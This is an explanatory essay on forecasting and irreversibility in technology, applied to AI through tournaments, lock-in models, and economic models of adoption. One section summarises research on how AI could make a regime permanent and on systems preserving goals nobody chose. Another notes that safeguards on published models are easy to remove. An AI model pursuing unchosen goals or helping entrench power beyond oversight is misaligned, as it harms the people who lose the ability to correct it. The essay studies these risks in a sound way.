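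Recent tournaments allow a stricter test, because forecasters give probabilities for questions set in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

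Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than four independent errors would be.

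The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. An official who raised these forecasts because the forecasters had underestimated AI progress would have made them even less accurate.

The organisers also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the present trend will continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster will do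 well on questions about unlikely events, even though it would miss any disaster that did occur.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

Experts have continued to underestimate some kinds of AI progress. In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

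A reader commented on the article that the test had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Reaching the forecast for 2030 therefore took four more correct answers. That makes the result less dramatic, but it is still well ahead of what the experts expected.

The panel did only slightly better in spring 2026, when it forecast the length of software task that an AI system could complete 80% of the time. Length here means the time the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6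 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the predicted increase had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI will match people at most work, but the forecasts have moved a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey published in 2018, whose median answer was 2061, with one from 2023, whose median was 2047. Researchers may have learned from real progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing such machines about 15 to 25 years away. We can't tell which from the surveys alone.

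### Forecasting what a technology will do to society

A forecast of what a machine can do is different from a forecast of what will happen once people have it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes both. It covers 421 people who answered a survey about the year ahead, most of whom had found it through social media or a newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

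| Question | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
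| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, except for cybersecurity. They were also easier than they look in the table, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the mathematics score to 24% and the software score to 71.7% before some people answered.

The two social forecasts were much less accurate. Revenue was almost twice the prediction, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Public concern rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, when forecasters had expected about 1.5. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast social effects less well partly because they have less good data. Two questions in one year are too few to show how large the difference usually is, and neither measures harm.

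Economists face the same difficulty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy (sample sizes from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The paper reports that the median person in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-term forecasts.

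The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even if they all knew what AI systems would be able to do in 2030, they would still disagree a lot about jobs and growth.

### Foreseeable in kind

A critic may reply that people can often foresee the kind of harm even when they cannot foresee the details. Fleming knew that small doses of penicillin could produce resistance, and that was enough to justify using it carefully, even though he did not know which bacteria would become resistant or in which hospitals.

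Perrow's own work supports this reply. In his 2001 encyclopedia article, he wrote that there was no engineering need to store used nuclear fuel in pools on top of power plants, where a power failure could release radioactivity. Ten years later, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and officials wrongly feared that the pool above reactor 4 had boiled dry. Perrow had not predicted a tsunami or named the plant, but moving the fuel would have removed the danger whatever caused the power failure.

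This reply is right about many technologies, and it weakens the claim that foresight is hopeless. Merton himself declined to say whether planning in general was possible. But a warning about a kind of harm is useful only if it is specific enough to suggest what to do. In 1930 a chemist could have warned, correctly, that a gas that never breaks down might do something unexpected somewhere. That warning might have justified limiting production while chemists found out where the gas went, but it would not have given them a reason to study ozone in particular.

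Forecasting can still help with narrower tasks. When a quantity has followed a steady trend, extending the trend over a year or two gives a reasonable estimate, and the median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a measurement passes a certain level, which protects them if progress is faster than the median expert expects. A wide spread of forecasts is also useful, because officials can see from it that they shouldn't rely on a single figure.

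A good record on short-term questions does not show whom to trust about the largest dangers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

AI may soon make forecasting cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, relies on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about the old scores is fair. If the models are as good as the institute thinks, they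 could estimate the chances of thousands of known dangers. But the test uses questions that people have already written, so it does not measure whether a model can find a danger nobody has listed.

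## Why are some technologies hard to take back?

People can limit a harm they failed to foresee if they can still change the technology that causes it. But by the time the harm appears, change has often become slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible. David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

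### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need both knowledge of those effects and the power to change the technology. They seldom have both at once. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments and engineers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but changing course is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

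More research before launch can only partly solve this problem, because many effects appear only once a technology is widely used. By then, the technology has become part of social and economic life, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains.

Collingridge advised people to choose options that let them discover a mistake quickly, before it does much damage, and correct it at little expense, because he did not expect better prediction to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he looked for: long construction times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

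Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. It could build one large plant for £2 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for £250 million each. All ten small plants would cost £500 million more than the large one. But if the country turned out to need only 400 megawatts, it could stop after four small plants and would have spent £1 billion instead of £2 billion. If the country will need either 400 or 1,000 megawatts, the small plants are cheaper on average when the chance of needing only 400 is more than one in three.

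Croy objects that Collingridge still needs some of the prediction he wanted to do without. Correctable options usually cost more, and the extra money is wasted if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, so somebody has to estimate the chance of a serious mistake. Croy would have developers include some correctable options among those they pursue, without requiring every technology to be correctable.

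This is a good objection to a general rule for power plants. It is weaker when a possible mistake is worldwide and permanent, because avoiding even a small chance of it may justify the extra cost. People can also judge how correctable a technology is without predicting the harm. The makers of CFCs, for example, could have known that nobody could collect the gas once it leaked.

Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often quote Collingridge's dilemma and neglect most of his remedy, but they also find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, but he did not explain how to decide who is affected, or how those people would gain influence over governments and large firms. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

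### Materials, organisms and knowledge

Some materials last long after people stop making them. CFC-12, the refrigerant that Midgley demonstrated in 1930, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average. If a constant share of it breaks down each year, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/100), so about 37% remains after a century and 10% after 230 years. Spending more would do little to speed this up. Gas still inside an old refrigerator is much easier to deal with, because a recycling firm can remove and destroy it.

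Living things can keep multiplying after people stop releasing them. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia is now thought to have more than 200 million of them. Killing most of such a population only reduces it temporarily, because a population that doubles every year can recover from losing 99% of its members in less than seven years.

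People can sometimes eradicate an invasive species from an island. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait across South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, to kill its rats. The project cost about £10 million, and in 2018 surveyors confirmed that no rats were left. Nobody has a method for eradicating toads across northern Australia, so for now their spread is irreversible in practice.

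Knowledge is even harder to remove, because a single surviving copy is enough to spread it again. People can lose practical skills, though. In the 2000s the United States wanted to renew some of its nuclear warheads and found that it had forgotten how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. The government spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make the material again. Neglect can slow a technology that depends on rare skills, but a determined government can recover it.

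### Arthur's model of lock-in

A technology can also become hard to replace because so many people use it. Makers improve it as they gain experience, and other firms sell equipment that works with it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur modelled its effects in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and developed the work in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

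In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at the time. They cannot wait or change their minds.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. With no earlier users, a buyer values the technology they prefer at 10 points and the other at 7. Each earlier user adds 2 points to the value of A and 3 points to the value of B, because B has more room for improvement. Suppose two buyers who prefer A happen to arrive first:

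| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A |
| 2 | A | 12 | 7 | A |
| 3 | B | 11 | 10 | A |
| 4 | B | 13 | 10 | A |

The third buyer prefers B but chooses A, because A already has two users. Every later buyer will also choose A, since A keeps improving and B does not. If the same four people had arrived in the opposite order, all of them would have chosen B. After 100 sales, a newcomer who naturally prefers A would get 210 points from A in the first case and 307 points from B in the second, so the order of arrival leaves even the people who like A best worse off in the first case.

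In Arthur's example, the gap between preferences is smaller, at 2 points, but each technology gains only 1 point for every ten users. By the figures in Puffert's *Path dependence*, a technology takes the whole market once it leads by more than 20 users. Until then, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* works out this comparison in detail. If the two technologies start level, each has an even chance of winning. A technology that gets 10 users ahead wins about three times in four.

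An inferior technology can also win without luck. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 points at first and gains 1 point for every ten users, while B starts at 4 points and gains 3 for every ten. Everyone buys A, although B would be worth more than A if both had the same number of users, above 30.

A government that knew this could pay early buyers enough to make up the difference. Establishing B would take about 63 points in total at the start, but about 207 if the government waited until 50 people had bought A. This illustrates both halves of the Collingridge dilemma, because acting is cheapest when nobody has yet seen how much B can improve. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, but that a large enough one can still drive out the dominant technology.

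### Does this happen in real markets?

Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as much. In his account, petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars.

The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout reduced jamming in an early typewriter. Arthur repeated a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard, from the 1930s, was 35% faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that such claims came from dubious experiments. Other studies they cited put the advantage at only 2% to 6%, according to Puffert.

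In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) argue that nobody has documented a case of avoidable lock-in to an inferior technology in a private market. They reason that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. Puffert replies that the owner cannot do this without knowing which technology will turn out better, and with new technologies people often don't know.

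Their disagreement matters less for the road-to-hell problem than for economics, because an unforeseen harm is just as hard to remove whichever side is right. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people with limited foresight can make choices they later regret and find costly to change. They deny only that such choices show a market failure.

### Infrastructure, interests and rivals

Equipment that has to fit together can preserve an old choice for centuries. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, took his track width from horse-drawn coal trams near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways now use it, Puffert says, although most engineers have favoured wider track. None of Stephenson's equipment is still in service, but every new train or stretch of track has to fit the trains and track already in use. Railways can change the width, but only by paying for a great deal of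 new equipment at once.

Planners can also strengthen this dependence by trying to be careful. Collingridge described how electricity companies built extra power stations in case demand rose. Customers used more electricity because it was available. This made the high forecasts seem correct, so the companies built even more stations.

A widely used technology also gains defenders, because some people's income or reputation depends on it. These defenders may include experts who advise governments. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead industry. His findings led to a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Voters and courts can defeat such interests, but this can take decades, during which the harm continues.

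Rivalry between countries creates a different obstacle. A railway company would gladly change its track if all its neighbours did too, but a country may want to keep a powerful weapon even if every other country gives theirs up. Each country knows this about the others. A country that dismantles its own weapons still faces the danger from everyone else's, and removing that danger requires an agreement that countries can check and enforce.

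### Entrenched technologies that people removed

Arthur illustrated lock-in with drivers on an island who all end up on one side of the road. Sweden escaped this kind of lock-in. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters wanted to keep driving on the left, but parliament later voted to change, and early on 3 September 1967 the whole country moved to the right. Railways in the American South had made a similar change in 1886. Over two days, workers moved one rail three inches along about 11,500 miles of track so that northern trains could use it.

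These changes succeeded because one authority, or a group of companies, could make everyone switch on a set date. The alternative already existed, and the old arrangement did not return by itself. Governments also removed leaded petrol and CFCs from sale, even though industries depended on them.

Such cases are good evidence that societies can overcome entrenchment once they decide to, but weaker evidence that they can stop effects that continue after the decision. For example, a ban on importing cane toads would not affect the toads already in Australia.

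### Published AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its responses. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can change or withdraw the model, but if it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already downloaded copies. Nobody can find and delete every private copy, so releasing the weights is irreversible in practice.

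The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that published models have safeguards that are easier to remove, and that people can use these models where nobody is monitoring. Permanence also has benefits. Researchers can keep studying a published model, and its maker cannot take it away from people who rely on it. Permanence matters more when a model could do great harm, for example by helping an amateur make a dangerous virus.

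Even models that a company controls can become hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months later than it had planned.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that early choices about training data and rules of behaviour can also have lasting effects, because developers may carry those choices over into later models.

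The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may establish rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm first. This version usefully differs from Collingridge's in treating regulation as something that can also become entrenched. His remedy would then apply to the rules too, which could have an expiry date or a required review after two years. Unlike a bad rule, which a government can repeal, published model weights cannot be recalled.

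### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Some researchers think advanced AI could lead to a much longer kind of lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), argue that it could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They have in mind AI that can do everything that human experts can do. Their argument has roughly these steps:

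1. An institution could store a detailed record of its values in digital form and preserve it almost perfectly.
2. It could use AI systems that understand those values and carry them out faithfully.
3. These systems would not grow old, and they could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise disobey.
4. If the institution had enough power, no outsider could overthrow it.

An institution can make errors in stored data very rare by keeping three copies of every digit and regularly correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one in a million chance of error between checks, the chance that two or more are wrong at the same check is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further.

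The second step requires very capable AI systems to follow a set of values in new situations, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Even if they failed to follow those values, lock-in could still happen, because the systems might preserve goals that nobody had chosen.

The weakest premise is that one institution would become powerful enough to have no serious rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their conclusion conditional on this. They imagine, for example, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution. No government has ever come close to that position. The institution would also have to be so stable that, to have an even chance of lasting a million years at a constant level of risk, its chance of collapse in any century could be no more than about 1 in 14,400. A defender can answer that the risk would fall over time, because an institution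 that had survived its early years would have fewer enemies.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe lock-in as one of several problems. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that people would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the group would probably have taken a much riskier course.

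Jedlička doubts that people would let AI take control without resisting. He thinks the public is too passive in scenarios by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which society gradually and irreversibly collapses or people lose their influence to AI systems. Workers have often organised against new machines, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop AI in different ways, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

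Jedlička's historical evidence shows more clearly that people resist than that they succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop the power loom, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance could even help one side gain lasting power if it led to a conflict that the side with better AI won.

If lock-in is possible, people would have to prevent it before any group became too strong to oppose. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and computer chip production across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties have access to the most advanced AI. This advice can conflict with the need to keep AI correctable, because a dangerous model is harder to withdraw when more people have a copy.

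## When does it pay to wait and learn?

When a technology may be hard to withdraw, people have a reason to delay deploying it until they know more, but they go without its benefits while they wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to weigh the benefits of waiting against those of acting sooner. Arrow and Fisher had in mind wild land, which a government can leave alone this year and develop next year, but can't easily restore after building on it.

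Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 this year. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and will bring another 10 next year, and a 30% chance that it will instead cause damage of 40 next year. Researchers will know which by the end of this year.

| Choice | Total if safe (70%) | Total if harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 | −30 | 5 |
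| Wait a year, then choose | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Deploy now, with a way back | 20 | 10 | 17 |

Even if the technology can't be withdrawn, deploying it now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better in that case, because people can learn whether the technology is safe and deploy it only if it is. If they could withdraw it before it did any damage, they should deploy it at once, because they would keep this year's benefit whatever the researchers found. Being able to withdraw it raises the best available result from 7 to 17, so that ability is worth up to 10.

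Quasi-option value is Arrow and Fisher's name for the extra value of keeping a choice open when people will learn more before they have to make it. In this example it is 7, because waiting is worth 7 with the research and 0 without it. Without the research, deploying next year would bring an expected loss of 5, so people who waited would never deploy.

In the example, deploying with no way back is better than doing nothing if the chance of harm is below 40%, but better than waiting only if the chance is below 25%. If the chance is between 25% and 40%, people who ask only whether the benefits outweigh the risks will deploy too early. This is true even for people who are not averse to risk, because the example compares only average outcomes.

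Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how reliable the research is. Suppose the researchers would catch a real harm only 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. Waiting would then be worth 4.6, slightly less than deploying at once. It would be worth more than deploying at once only if they caught a real harm more than 83% of the time.

The same reasoning supports acting early when the harm from waiting can't be undone. A doctor who waits for better evidence about a treatment while the patient is dying may lose the chance to use it.

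### A model of gradual adoption

Real technologies spread over many years, and the evidence about them arrives gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman modelled this situation with AI in mind. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

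The model uses these quantities:

- Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N.
- α is how well the new technology suits a sector.
- δ is the damage in that sector after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N.
- μ is the current probability that the technology has the flaw.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the flaw exists.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back.
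- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less a future benefit counts than a present one.

As long as no disaster happens, the probability μ that people assign to one falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to about 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

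The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of disaster as people currently judge it, and η is the chance of being stuck afterwards. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector, which gives up all the future output of the old technology and keeps running a new one that does more damage than good.

In one example, a sector's old technology has a quality of 1 and its new one 1.2, with α = 1 and δ = 1.5. The discount rate is 5%, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 3%, the disaster rate λ is 5% a year, and η is 0.5. Adopting now would gain 0.2 a year. Being stuck would mean losing 33.3 in output from the old technology (1 divided by 0.03), plus a net loss that starts at 0.6 a year and grows, worth 30 in total. Multiplying the sum, 63.3, by λ and η gives about 1.58, so the sector should adopt only if μ is below 0.2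 divided by 1.58, or about 12.6%.

Private firms would adopt sooner, because they bear only part of the damage. If a firm in this sector suffered damage of 1 instead of 1.5, it would adopt at any probability below 24%. At 20%, it would adopt at once, even though waiting would be better for society. A tax on using the technology could correct this. In the example, the tax would start at 0.15 a year and have to change with the evidence.

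A single tax for the whole economy may fail because the sectors that could do the most harm to others are not always the ones with the most to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. For such cases, they suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allowing it in the others.

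### Why faster improvement can justify more delay

If the new technology in the example improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the sector should adopt it only if the probability of the flaw were below about 8.6%. This is surprising because a technology that improves faster also has greater potential benefits.

The main reason is the assumption that damage grows with capability. After a disaster, a stuck sector's yearly net loss would grow by 4% a year, and at a 5% discount rate the discounted total of those losses would rise from 30 to 60. The benefits also grow faster, but most of them lie far in the future, so people would lose only a small share of them by starting a few years late.

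The quality gap between the two technologies also widens over time, which makes adoption more attractive. Given this widening gap and a starting probability of 20%, the sector should wait about five years if the new technology improves by 3% a year and about seven if it improves by 4%.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an old and a new technology start at equal quality and that the chance of disaster is 20%. They got this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. A disaster would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back. Under these assumptions, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt a new technology that grows at 2.6% a year, and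 almost 60 years to adopt one that grows at 3.8%.

Adoption starts slowly in both cases and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18. More sectors should be using the faster technology than the slower one for roughly the first two decades, though by then only about 7% of sectors should be using either. The case for more delay therefore applies to the riskiest sectors, which should wait much longer when the technology improves quickly.

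The result reverses if the damage doesn't grow with the technology's quality. In *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) repeat the calculation with fixed damage and find that faster improvement then favours faster adoption. Faster improvement also favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. But if people don't know how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large makes a longer wait worthwhile, even when the expected damage is small.

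The argument depends on whether the harm grows as the technology improves. A refrigerator that cools better does not make the CFCs inside it more dangerous to ozone. But a system that writes more convincing text can also write more convincing lies, and Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared harms of AI grow in this way. That seems right for deliberate misuse but is less clear for accidents, because improving a technology can include making it safer.

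The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are and note that faster adoption could be better if regulation could prevent misuse.

### What if harms appear only through use?

In this model, people learn at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and defend it by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the assumption is wrong for many of the harms people expect from AI.

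In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) contrasts learning by doing with "lab learning", his term for learning without deployment. His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period equals the share adopted, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. Society then chooses again in the second period.

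Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and 5 of damage in each period if AI is harmful. The chance of harm is 15%, and second-period results count for 0.9 as much as first-period ones. If society adopts a share x in the first period and can reverse that later, its expected payoff is

0.225 + 0.25x + 0.54x

The first term is the value of adopting AI in the second period without learning anything first. The second is the expected net benefit of using AI in the first period. The third is the value of learning, because more adoption raises the chance of discovering a harm in time to stop. All the terms in x are positive, so society should adopt AI fully in the first period, since it would lose the benefits and learn nothing by waiting.

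If adoption is irreversible, society must keep using whatever share it has already adopted, even after it discovers the harm. This adds a cost of 0.54x², and the payoff becomes

0.225 + 0.79x − 0.54x²

The best share is then 0.79 divided by 1.08, or about 73%. Two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft, one for each case, don't follow from its payoff functions. The table gives the best first-period adoption at other chances of harm, worked out from the payoff functions themselves:

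| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | All | 73% |
| 21% | None | All | 47% |
| 30% | None | All | None |
| 35% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn leads some people to adopt less and others to adopt more, depending on what they already believe. People who put the risk at 15% would adopt fully if they couldn't learn more, but hold some adoption back when they can. Those who put it at 21% would otherwise refuse, but the chance to learn leads them to adopt for nearly half of uses, because good news would allow them to extend adoption to more.

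*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument for general readers, applies the argument to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. A pause helps only if people learn about the harms during it. If they can't, they have little choice but to go ahead, unless they are very worried. The letter's signatories addressed this by calling for developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing and auditing shared safety rules, so Gans's argument is strongest against a pause with no such programme.

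### How good does the laboratory have to be?

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about most of the logic. They disagree about the factual question of how much people can find out before deployment, and the answer varies from one harm to another.

Laboratory tests work well when a product will behave the same way outside the laboratory. Governments already require tests before the sale of medicines and many other products whose main dangers are physical. Tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. A company can measure whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not whether pupils who have used it for five years will still learn to write. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. Football helmets similarly led players to tackle with their heads.

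Laboratory tests can be worth waiting for even if they are imperfect. In Gans's irreversible case with a 15% chance of harm, the best plan for learning by use has an expected payoff of 0.51. If society adopted nothing and relied on tests that would catch a real harm with probability s, its expected payoff would be 0.225 + 0.54s. Waiting would then be better if the tests caught the harm more than about 54% of the time. Improving the tests, which Gans also recommends, can therefore make a pause worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

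People can sometimes learn things from a limited trial that they can't learn in a laboratory. In a variant of the first example, people learn nothing by waiting but can try the technology on a tenth of its users. The trial earns 1 this year. If the technology is harmful, the trial causes 4 of damage and people stop. If it is safe, they deploy it everywhere next year. The expected value of the trial is 6.8, compared with 5 for full deployment and 0 for waiting.

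In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) argues for small experiments of this kind as an alternative to pausing AI development. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use a different model and arrive at a similar policy. Under their policy, a regulator decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must first test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator decides whether to allow public release. They find that taxes alone don't achieve the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. Some AI companies already release systems in stages.

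A trial protects people only if its damage stays in proportion to its size. In the first example, if a trial on a tenth of users could set off the full damage of 40, its expected value would fall from 6.8 to −4, which is worse than never using the technology. A trial of the invented virus that sterilised mice would have this problem, because a virus released in one field would soon spread everywhere.

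### Replacing one technology with another

Learning by use also makes it harder to switch to a safer alternative. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two new, competing technologies, each of which may be harmful. People learn only about the one they use, so their estimate of the other's risk stays the same. When companies replaced CFCs, for example, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut their use as well.

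Gans finds that a regulator can sometimes do better by putting more research money into the leading technology, even if it is harmful, than by funding the less popular one as insurance. The extra funding would continue until the leading technology's benefits exceed its damage. This result depends on his assumption that the damage is at most twice the value of a single research advance. In the main version of his model, the damage also stays the same size as the technology improves. If the damage grew with the technology's capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, more research could make the problem worse.

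In many of the cases he considers, Gans would rather make companies pay for harm afterwards than ban a technology beforehand, because the prospect of paying makes them take the risk into account. This works for damage that a company can afford. But a company with only £1 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes £10 billion of harm or £10 trillion.

### Which harms can people learn about safely?

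People can learn safely about a harm if it shows up in a laboratory, or if it appears soon after a small release and stops when the release stops. Many product defects and drug side effects are like this. In these cases, finding out does limited harm, and a fixed period of delay or restricted use is likely to be worthwhile.

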